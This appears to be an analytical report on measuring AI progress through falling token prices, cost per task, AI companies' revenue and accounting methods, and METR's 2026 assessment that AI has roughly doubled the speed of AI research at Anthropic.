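GPT-4o mini may also not have offered the same "level of AI" as GPT-4. OpenAI reported that people preferred GPT-4o mini's chat answers to GPT-4's, but it scored 82% on MMLU and GPT-4 scored 86%. In Epoch AI's data, the price of matching GPT-4 on MMLU had fallen only 17-fold by May 2024. It had fallen 208-fold by 5 February 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, four days before Altman's essay. This is a fall of about 17-fold a year, which makes Gemini 2.0 Flash better evidence for Altman's claim than GPT-4o mini.

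### Four things called the cost of AI

People use "the cost of AI" for at least four quantities, and each can change without the others.

| Quantity | What it measures | What else can move it |
|---|---|---|
| List price per token | What a provider charges for text | Discounts, competition, a new flagship model |
| Price at fixed performance | The cheapest way to reach a given test score | The choice of test and score |
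| Cost per task | The total bill for one job | Tokens used, retries |
| Provider's own cost | Chips, power and other expenses | How busy the chips are, length of the text |

A single model can have several list prices on the same day. In September 2026, a million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra cost $5 for customers who could wait, $10 at the standard rate and $20 in a faster mode. OpenAI described the price of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as promotional, so that price could later rise without any change in the model.

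The standard prices of OpenAI's flagship models fell for more than two years and then rose:

| Model | Released | Input | Output | Average (3 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30 | $60 | $37.50 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $5 | $15 | $7.50 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | $1.25 | $10 | $3.44 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | $1.75 | $14 | $4.81 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | $5 | $30 | $11.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10 | $50 | $20 |

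A token from the flagship cost almost six times as much in September 2026 as in August 2025. Over the full three and a half years, the price only about halved. Astra is far more capable than GPT-4, so this doesn't contradict Altman, but anyone who expected the price of OpenAI's best model to fall tenfold every year would have been badly wrong.

Prices across the market have fallen at a middling rate. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the price of economy models halved every 1.10 years (1.9× a year) and the price of mid-tier models every 1.55 years (1.6× a year). The mid-tier rate is almost the same as Altman's version of Moore's law. The paper also reports a fall of about 600× from 2020 to 2026, which would be nearly 3× a year. That is faster than either tier's rate, perhaps because it compares an expensive early model with a cheap recent one, as the 150× figure did. None of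 these rates accounts for quality, and an economy model in 2026 is much better than one from 2022.

Outsiders know least about the provider's own cost. In a note to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps half the price of its GPT models as gross margin, while the Chinese company Moonshot sells its Kimi K2.6 close to cost. GPT-5.5's price was $30 per million output tokens, 7.5 times Kimi's $4. If the guesses are right, those tokens cost OpenAI $15 to provide, only about 3.75 times what they cost Moonshot.

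### From 9× to 900× a year

Altman's wording best matches the price at fixed performance. Epoch AI studied this price in 2025. It took the scores of well-known models on six benchmarks, listed the cheapest models that later matched each score, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their prices. This gave the range of 9× to 900× a year. For GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the price fell 40× a year.

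The 9× extreme seems to come from the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. That price fell from $3.25 to $0.12 in 18 months, a 27-fold drop, or about 9-fold per year.

The 900× figure seems to come from the price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. Four models define the trend line, starting with GPT-4o at $7.50 in May 2024 and ending with Microsoft's small Phi 4 at $0.12 that December. The price fell about 60-fold in those seven months, and the 900-fold fall is an extrapolation to a full year that nobody observed. Epoch AI itself warned that the fastest drops were all recent and might not last.

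The choice of test can matter as much as the choice of period. In March 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku matched GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond for $0.50 per million tokens. On MMLU, where Haiku scored 71%, the cheapest model that matched GPT-4 was GPT-4 Turbo, at $15. The price of "GPT-4-level AI" that month therefore differed by a factor of 30 between the two tests. The MMLU price is probably the better guide, because random guessing on GPQA Diamond's four-option questions would score 25%.

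### How *The Price of Progress* reached 3×

Epoch AI's study compared prices per token, so a model that needed ten times as many tokens to get the same score would have looked just as cheap. Gundlach and colleagues corrected for this by calculating the cost of running a whole benchmark. They took archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens that each model had used in Epoch AI's tests. Their equation was

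log(cost of the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × (log-odds of the score) + β₂ × time.

The coefficient β₂ measures how the cost of reaching the same score changes over time. With natural logarithms and time in years, a value of −1.67 means the cost falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year. The estimate uses only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, since a customer who cared only about score and cost would have had no reason to buy the others.

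The cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 a year on practice problems for AIME, an American school mathematics competition. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimate was 4.7 a year, but it rested on only 13 data points. Its 90% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 32, so the cost may have risen. Gundlach and colleagues summarised the result as a fall of 5× to 10× a year.

That range includes Altman's figure at its upper end but also reflects lower profit margins and cheaper chips. Their 3× for algorithms excludes both. Anyone can host an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They attributed the extra fall across all models to competition. For hardware, they used an estimate that the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls 30% a year (1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43×).

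| | GPQA Diamond | AIME practice problems |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Open models only | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Implied effect of competition | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43× | 1.43× |
| Left for better algorithms | 3.2× | 3.3× |

The 3× comes from the last row, and the agreement between two different tests supports it. However, the 90% intervals are wide, at 1.5× to 6.8× for science and 1.4× to 7.9× for mathematics. The result also depends on which models are included. Across all open models, including those that earlier models had beaten, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2× a year, which is less than hardware alone would explain. A reasonable explanation, given in the paper, is that developers also design models for speed and for other skills. The result depends on the hardware figure too. With the 91% improvement that Epoch AI found between chips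 bought in 2024 and in 2025, only about 2.4× would be left for algorithms on GPQA Diamond.

The savings from overtraining and distillation are harder to remove. Tadepalli, who uses the 3.2× in his model, cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute gives a roughly tenfold saving each time someone uses the model. Some of the fall in price therefore comes from developers moving costs from use to training.

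Prices also fell much faster for high scores than for low ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31× a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, but only 1.7× a year in the lowest. Altman's single rate of 10× a year lies between the two.

A comparison from 2026 gives a lower figure than his. Kimi K2.6 scores about 152 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, close to GPT-5's 150. Its output tokens cost $4 per million in May, compared with $10 for GPT-5 the previous August, a fall of about 3× a year. This estimate is probably low, because a cheaper model with a similar score may have existed. It also leaves out input prices and the number of tokens each model uses.

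### Cheaper tokens and a bigger bill

Cheaper tokens can come with a higher bill if each task uses more of them. Suppose a company pays $10 per million tokens and a model uses 100,000 tokens per task. A year later the price has fallen tenfold, but the company has switched to a model that reasons at length and uses 20 times as many tokens:

| | Price per million tokens | Tokens per task | Cost per task |
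|---|---|---|---|
| First year | $10 | 100,000 | $1 |
| Second year | $1 | 2,000,000 | $2 |

The cost per task has doubled. If the company also gives the new model three times as many tasks because it is so useful, its total bill is six times as large, even though the supplier could accurately advertise a 90% price cut.

The cost of a result can also fall while the price per token rises. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a summary of work by Epoch AI, describes two OpenAI models that each solved about 27% of a set of university-level mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting used 5 million. Between the two models, OpenAI's list price more than tripled, from $4.40 to $14 per million output tokens, but the total cost of the output fell by a factor of 2.7, from about $189 to $70.

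Agents have pushed token use up again. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk by Artificial Analysis, gives 20 to 100 turns per task as typical for agents. At each turn the model has to process the whole conversation so far. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens (an invented figure), a task with 50 turns involves

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,275,000 input tokens,

although the conversation is only 50,000 tokens long at the end. At Astra's standard price that would cost $12.75. Providers give large discounts on text that a model has recently processed and stored, which is called cached input. With caching, the same input would cost about $1.85. A headline about the price per token leaves out both effects.

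Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark with its record-holding model rose 3× to 18× a year, while the cost of achieving a fixed score fell 5× to 10×. Only five to seven models set records on each test, so the size of the rise is uncertain. Some runs of SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars, and OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model on the ARC-AGI puzzles at a high setting.

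Artificial Analysis made these bills easier to compare in June 2026, when it began publishing a cost per task, which is the total cost of running its Intelligence Index divided by the number of tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported these figures in July:

| Model | Cost per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $2.75 | Highest |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.04 | 1 point lower |
| Kimi K3 | $0.94 | 3 points lower |
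| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.21 | not compared here |

A customer paid 2.6 times as much for the last point. On OpenAI's September price list, Sol's tokens cost 17 to 20 times as much as Luna's, but Sol cost only five times as much per task. If the prices were the same in July, Luna used roughly three to four times as many tokens per task as Sol, and comparing token prices made Luna look much cheaper relative to Sol than it was.

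New models can also be both better and cheaper. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis found that Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* now charts the cost per task at fixed levels of general capability, which is closer to Altman's "given level of AI" than price per token.

### What an hour of work costs

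If agents replace human labour, it is natural to compare their cost with wages. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that METR's time horizons show the best performance a model can reach, whatever it costs. He took a METR chart of time horizons at different budgets and divided each budget by the corresponding time horizon to get a cost per hour of human work replaced.

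The models' lowest costs ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Costs rose steeply near the limit of each model's ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, so the budget per task rose from about $10 to $240, 24 times as much for a task 2.7 times as long. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour and would still fail half the time.

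Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. He acknowledged that the chart covered few models, that he hadn't plotted cost against release date, and that METR had estimated the costs of the newer OpenAI models from those of o1, an expensive older model. He suspected that the newer models were several times cheaper than METR estimated.

A 2026 reanalysis of METR's data reached the opposite conclusion. It compared the cost of running models on tasks they completed with the cost of paying people to do the same work. For tasks close to each model's 50% horizon, the AI cost about 3% as much as a person, and that ratio showed no upward trend across successive models. When the analysis counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 of the human price, the horizon still doubled about every three months.

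Much of the disagreement is about what Ord's budgets measure. Each budget caps spending on any single task. To reach a horizon of 1.6 hours, GPT-5 also has to succeed on some four-hour tasks, so the cap must be high enough to cover those. Dividing that cap by 1.6 hours therefore overstates the hourly cost of a typical task. In the reanalysis, GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method needs a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range.

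The reanalysis gives a better estimate of what a company would pay for a typical task, but its 3% figure is probably too low for a whole workload. Models may succeed mainly on cheap tasks, and the figure excludes the human time needed to check the results. Still, costs would have to be many times higher to reach human wages, and nothing in the newer data suggests that they were approaching that level.

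### Token demand and the capacity to meet it

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the number of tokens processed was growing about 10× a year, both at Google and across all providers. One estimate of the worldwide total was 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Google alone processed 1.2 billion a second. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 700 million each. Apple reportedly let some engineers spend up to $300 a day on AI.

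If use grows tenfold a year and prices fall tenfold, total spending stays flat. If prices fall only 1.6× a year, as in Du's mid-tier, spending grows more than sixfold. Altman expected lower prices to lead to much more use, so rising bills are consistent with his claim.

Token counts are a poor measure of the work AI does. They combine input with output and small models with large ones, and an agent that rereads its conversation 50 times adds to the total each time. A tenfold increase in tokens therefore doesn't mean that AI does ten times as much useful work.

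The supply of tokens depends on the chips' memory and the length of conversations, as well as the number of chips. To write each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters and the stored conversation from memory, so memory speed often limits output more than arithmetic speed. Long conversations can also fill a chip's fast memory, and SemiAnalysis explains that providers then have to move some of the stored text to slower memory. Epoch AI estimated that all of Nvidia's Blackwell chips together could write 20 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6 if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million, or 40 times fewer, if each contained 128,000.

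In Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6× in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6×. Faster memory probably explains part of the difference. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the world's total memory bandwidth was growing 4.1× a year and compute 3.4×. Better software for running models may explain some of the rest.

The November figures also allow a rough estimate of how fast providers' own costs fall. Each unit of raw computing capacity could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If a dollar also buys 1.49× as much computing power each year, the long-run average on Epoch AI's dashboard, the hardware cost of a fixed amount of agent work falls by

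1.8 × 1.49 ≈ 2.7× a year.

This assumes that the model stays the same and leaves out the cost of power and staff. It is well short of 10×, so a larger fall in price at fixed performance must have other causes, such as smaller models that match older ones, or thinner margins.

Capacity growth of 4.6× is also less than half of the growth in tokens. Epoch AI expected a shortage to raise the price of tokens from large models, while everyday users moved to smaller, cheaper ones. OpenAI's flagship prices rose over the next four months, but that may be only because Astra costs more to run than GPT-5.5. Some increases don't appear on price lists. When Anthropic reduced what subscribers could use at peak hours, those who got fewer tokens for the same fee paid more per token.

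### What falling prices mean for the frontier

The yearly fall in price at fixed performance is a catch-up rate measured in dollars. It helps predict how soon people will be able to afford today's best AI performance, but not how much the best performance will improve.

The first observation in Altman's essay is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, 10× cheaper does not mean 10× smarter, because a developer that can afford ten times the resources gains one fixed step in intelligence and needs another tenfold increase for the next.

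Cheaper computation can still help improve the most capable models, because developers also run models to produce training data and to practise tasks during reinforcement learning. Customers can also spend the savings on longer reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much of the improvement in benchmark scores came with higher spending. Among models with the best scores for their cost, holding the cost of running the test constant roughly halved the rate of progress on GPQA Diamond, from 1.30 to 0.68 in log-odds a year. On the AIME problems, the rate fell only from 2.6 to 2.2.

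Those results don't settle how much the best scores depend on spending. For the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond, controlling for cost left the rate unchanged at 1.0 a year, but seven models are too few to separate the effect of higher spending from that of better technology.

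## Revenue as a measure of AI progress

Token prices and token use determine AI companies' revenue. Investors follow annualized revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic as the clearest signal of demand, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. People can easily read fast revenue growth as fast progress in AI.

In the autumn of 2026, news reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue at both $70 billion and $50 billion, and described its revenue both as having almost tripled and as stagnating. These claims can all be right, and so can the $40 billion figure that comes from multiplying its latest quarter's revenue by four.

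### What OpenAI's figures measured

Recognized revenue is what a company records in its accounts as it delivers what customers have paid for. If someone pays $240 in January for a year's subscription, the company recognizes $20 a month. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier.

There is no standard way to calculate a run rate. Companies may scale up the revenue of a quarter, a month or even a single day, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI declined to comment on its method. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes the run rate as income from active subscriptions plus a yearly projection of customers' recent usage. Augment Pulse points out that some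 companies annualize bookings instead of revenue, so their run rates can include sales they haven't yet delivered.

| Description | Quantity | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Almost tripled | Recognized revenue | Third quarter of 2026 against third quarter of 2025 |
| $40 billion | Recognized revenue, times four | July to September 2026 |
| $50 billion | Run rate, OpenAI's own method | End of September, and again end of November |
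| $70 billion | Run rate, with partner sales counted in full | September |
| Stagnating | Change in the run rate | October and November |

The gap between $40 billion and $50 billion probably comes from growth during the quarter. Landymore puts OpenAI's growth between the second and third quarters at 50%. If the run rate rose by that much between the end of June and the end of September, it went from about $33 billion to $50 billion. With steady growth it would have averaged about $41 billion, or $10.3 billion for the quarter, which is close to the reported figure.

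Then growth stopped. Forlini, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the run rate was still roughly $50 billion at the end of November. This was about 20% below OpenAI's internal expectations, which must have been a little over $60 billion.

OpenAI's revenue was growing about 3× a year measured over the past year, 5× a year at the third quarter's pace, and 1× a year (no growth) at the pace of the next two months. A headline could still report growth for the flat period. If the run rate stays at $50 billion through December, fourth-quarter revenue will be $12.5 billion, up 25% from the third quarter, even though sales didn't grow within the quarter.

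### How $50 billion became $70 billion

The other $20 billion comes from a difference in accounting. In *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, Mills (2026) traced the $70 billion figure to information that investors had received because they wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic.

Both companies sell some of their services through cloud providers. When a customer pays a provider $100 for Anthropic's models, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. This is called gross booking. OpenAI uses net booking for certain partner sales, which means it records only its own share. Both methods comply with US accounting rules. The accounting professor Francine McKenna told Mills that the choice depends on who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product.

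With an invented cut of $30 and other costs of $60, the same sale looks like this:

| | Gross booking | Net booking |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $70 |
| Cloud provider's cut | $30 | already deducted |
| Other costs | $60 | $60 |
| Profit | $10 | $10 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 10% | 14% |

Net revenue can also fall without the developer losing a customer. If a client switches from buying directly to buying through a cloud provider, the developer's net revenue from that client drops by 30% in this example, while its gross revenue doesn't change.

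The correction was no evidence of weaker demand, since customers were spending just as much as before, but many people took it as bad news about AI in general. Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, reported that AI shares fell on the day of Mills's article. Investors who had thought the $70 billion was OpenAI's usual measure did have reason to reconsider the company. Anyone who later compared September's $70 billion with November's $50 billion would have calculated a 29% fall, even though the run rate hadn't changed.

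Tech Jack Solutions made a related mistake about Anthropic, confusing a difference in periods with a difference in accounting. It compared Anthropic's run rate of $47 billion in May with a revenue estimate of $10.9 billion, and attributed the $36 billion gap to gross booking. According to Augment Pulse, the $10.9 billion was Anthropic's projection for the second quarter alone. Four such quarters come to $43.6 billion, which leaves a gap of $3.4 billion that growth during the quarter could easily explain.

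### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, gave outsiders their first detailed look at the company's finances in October 2026. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) noted in *Anthropic, First Read* that Anthropic books its cloud-marketplace sales gross.

*Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays each of them, so outsiders can't calculate exactly what its revenue would be under OpenAI's method.

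The two companies' figures can still be roughly compared on the same basis. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion. If 40% of that came through the marketplaces, its net revenue was $15.6 billion if the providers kept a fifth of those sales, or $13.6 billion if they kept half. Including partner sales would raise OpenAI's $10 billion to about $14 billion, assuming they raise it in the same proportion as they raised the run rate. Anthropic was ahead in each comparison, so its lead over OpenAI that quarter was probably real, though smaller than the raw figures suggest.

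Anthropic's revenue grew extremely fast by any method, but the rate depends on which dates are compared. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $386 million for 2024 and $4.585 billion for 2025, followed by $4.731 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.555 billion in the second. In the original prospectus, Anthropic gave its third-quarter revenue only as 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024.

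| Comparison | Growth | As a factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 to 2025 | 11.9× | 12× |
| Second quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | 14.7× | 15× |
| Last quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2026 | 86× | 13× |
| First to second quarter of 2026 | 2.44× | 36× |
| Second to third quarter of 2026 | 1.47× | 4.7× |

The 86× figure is accurate, but it doesn't show that growth slowed sharply. Cape Fear Advisors observed that the third quarter was the first in the filing to add fewer dollars of revenue than the previous quarter.

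Revenue growth does not measure the speed of AI progress. Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 36× a year to less than 5× within one quarter, but progress at the frontier did not slow in the same way. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September, scored almost exactly what the trend line for Epoch AI's capabilities index predicted.

Anthropic's run rate then jumped to about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Its actual revenue over the twelve months to September was less than $37 billion. Both numbers describe the company fairly, but a person who read the run rate as a year's sales would get more than twice the actual figure. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) describes the increase as a one-month surge and cites the filing's warning that growth may slow sharply.

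### Sales and capability can move separately

Revenue can grow because a company has found a new way to charge for the models it already has. At the end of August 2026, OpenAI announced that its advertising business had reached a run rate of $1 billion (Battelle, *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, 2026). By early December, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the figure at $3 billion after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holiday period (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). A run rate of $3 billion is $8.2 million a day projected over a year. The last $1 billion came from the shopping season, and a few days of heavy advertising in late November are a poor guide to a whole year.

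Higher prices, more users and more tokens per task also raise revenue without any improvement in the models.

A company can also release a very capable model without selling more. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November as one of the two best models on Epoch AI's index, and the run rate stayed flat over the next two weeks, though that is a short time for a new model to affect sales. But Forlini also reports that several early testers disliked GPT-6.2, and one of them preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. Customers pay for what is useful to them, which may differ from what benchmarks measure.

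A developer's revenue also depends on its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to a period when its models compared less well with competitors' in practical use. Some users disliked several of its Opus models, the data-retention terms for its Fable model put customers off, and OpenAI's Astra model was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter for seasonal reasons. If he is right about the competition, OpenAI's strong new model contributed to Anthropic's slower sales, and anyone who measured AI progress by Anthropic's revenue would have counted that advance as a slowdown.

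Adding up the revenue of all developers would remove much of this effect, since the total doesn't change when a customer switches between them. It would require every company to book partner sales in the same way. It would also miss the use of models that people download and run themselves, such as Amazon's new open model Ergo, because their developers may earn nothing from it.

### Counting the same money twice

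Adding up the sales of all AI companies, including chipmakers and cloud providers, counts some money more than once, because each company's revenue is partly another AI company's spending.

Suppose a customer pays $100 to use Claude through a cloud marketplace. Anthropic pays the cloud provider $20 in commission and $48 for computing power, and the provider spends $40 on Nvidia chips. (The $48 matches the share of revenue that Rijo reports for Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs. The other amounts are invented.)

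| Company | Revenue | Paid to the next company | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | $68 | $32 |
| Cloud provider | $68 | $40 | $28 |
| Nvidia | $40 | left out | $40 |
| Total | $208 | $108 | $100 |

The three companies report $208 of revenue between them, but the customer spent only $100. Economists avoid this double counting by summing value added, which is each company's revenue minus what it pays its suppliers.

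In November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, according to Xinhua. Data centers accounted for about 93% of it, or $108 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion in the third quarter. Adding their revenue to Nvidia's would give $143 billion, but that could count some money twice, because some of the $27 billion went to cloud providers that buy Nvidia's chips.

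The comparison also shows how far chip sales are ahead of model sales. Nvidia's data-center customers include many companies besides these two developers' suppliers. These customers will use the chips for years and are buying them now because they expect future sales. Anthropic, for example, typically contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Strauss and O'Reilly. Nvidia's growth is therefore evidence of buyers' expectations for AI, which could be wrong.

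Some AI revenue also comes from money that the seller invested in its customer. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell its models. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, adds that Anthropic has agreed to $161.2 billion of leases with the chip company Broadcom. In a hypothetical case where Amazon invested $10 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spent it all on Amazon's servers, Amazon's cloud revenue would rise by $10 billion before any outside customer paid for anything.

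Because of these connections, bad news about one company can also lower the share prices of others. On the day that reports of OpenAI's flat revenue came out, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12%. Nvidia's fell 8%, though its chief executive had also faced a difficult Senate hearing the day before.

### The case for revenue

Revenue, unlike capability indexes, has a true zero, so "tripled" means the same thing at $1 billion as at $10 billion.

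Revenue also reflects the judgment of people spending their own or their employer's money. A developer can train a model to do well on a particular test, but persuading thousands of companies to keep paying for a product that doesn't help them is harder. These companies' work includes messy tasks that benchmarks leave out. For this reason, the 2026 essay that found no good scale for AI capability describes economic indicators as perhaps the least bad summary. The amount buyers will pay for an upgrade shows its value to them but not how much more capable the model is.

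This is a good argument for revenue as a measure of economic importance. It is a weaker argument for revenue as a measure of AI's value to users, because customers may pay much less than a service is worth to them. Revenue can also overstate demand when investors' money pays for purchases. The essay mentions circular financing and subsidized demand, and notes that AI companies' revenue has grown roughly exponentially while effects on employment remain hard to see.

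Auditing gives revenue only a limited advantage as a measure. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that auditors have checked Anthropic's annual accounts but not its results for 2026. The latest audited figure was $4.6 billion for 2025, when the company was already quoting a run rate nearly 18 times as high. Audits also wouldn't make two companies' revenues comparable if one booked gross and the other net, since both methods can be correct.

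Profit isn't a simpler measure. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104.0 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94.3 billion of it came from convertible notes and similar contracts. The company's valuation had risen, so the shares it owed investors were worth more, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. The operating loss was $1.3 billion.

Strauss and O'Reilly propose that AI developers report tokens processed and revenue per token, using a common definition of a token, much as US regulators require oil producers to report how much they produce, their average sale price and their average production cost. Outsiders could then separate the effects of price and volume. A 15-fold rise in revenue could come from 30 times as many tokens at half the price, which would suggest much wider use. It could also come from five times as many tokens at triple the price, which would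 suggest that customers were willing to pay far more for each token, perhaps because the models were better. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't give the numbers needed to distinguish these cases.

### Revenue forecasts

In December 2025, Dario Amodei told Fortune that it was "maybe even the most likely world" that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year (Fortune, 2026). By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was ahead by $17.0 billion to $10 billion. But the forecast compared two companies' revenue, so it could have come true in a year when AI hardly improved, if enough customers had switched from OpenAI to Anthropic.

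The companies' own short-range forecasts had mixed results. Anthropic's projection of $10.9 billion for the second quarter was 6% too low. OpenAI's target for the autumn was about 25% higher than what it achieved. The companies had their own sales data and product plans, so outsiders who extrapolate revenue over several years should expect much larger errors.

*Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) showed how much revenue forecasts can differ depending on the growth rate used. Carrying the third quarter's slowdown forward gave Anthropic about $82 billion of revenue in the next year. The slowest of eight growth rates measured from the prospectus gave $193 billion, more than twice as much. The lower forecast soon looked cautious because Anthropic's run rate at the end of October was already $81 billion, so a year of sales at that level would nearly match the forecast without further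 growth.

Forecasting AI capability from any of these revenue figures would require converting dollars into what the models can do. That would be possible if the two had a steady relationship, but in 2026 Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed sharply while the best models kept improving at about the usual pace.

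## The claim that AI has doubled the speed of AI progress

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the speed-up was probably due to AI.

The claim covers one company and includes models it hasn't released, so it can be true even if the best public models have kept to their earlier trend. It also describes a change in a growth rate, so its meaning depends on which quantity is measured and which earlier period is used for comparison.

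### METR's access and its main measure

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try them and was not given the chance.

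Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. It removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other developers speed up. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's estimates of the acceleration vary considerably:

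| Estimate | Recent pace relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9× (95% confidence interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| AECI, other reasonable analyses | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2×, with 1.3× or 3× no surprise |

METR gave two possible explanations for the 1.4×. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The first presumably supports the lower estimate, and the second the higher one.

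All of these figures are for well-specified tasks, and METR was uncertain how far they extend to other work. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. METR published a chart of the scores, so readers can roughly check the 1.9× figure, but they mostly have to take the 80% on trust.

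### Twice as fast as when?

METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, a period of about 19 months. Both Bot Mutiny and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, give those dates. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) Other accounts changed them:

| Account | Earlier period |
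|---|---|
| METR's assessment | March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* | the twelve months before October 2025 |
| Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* | "a year ago" |
| Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* | the year and a half before 2026 |

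The Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani has the least accurate wording. Taken literally, it compares the fast period with November 2025, a year before the report appeared, which by METR's dates was already in the first weeks of that period. Linch's version has nearly the right length but moves the start of the fast period to January 2026.

### Anthropic's threshold

The choice of baseline matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI doing that research, rather than to more compute or other inputs.

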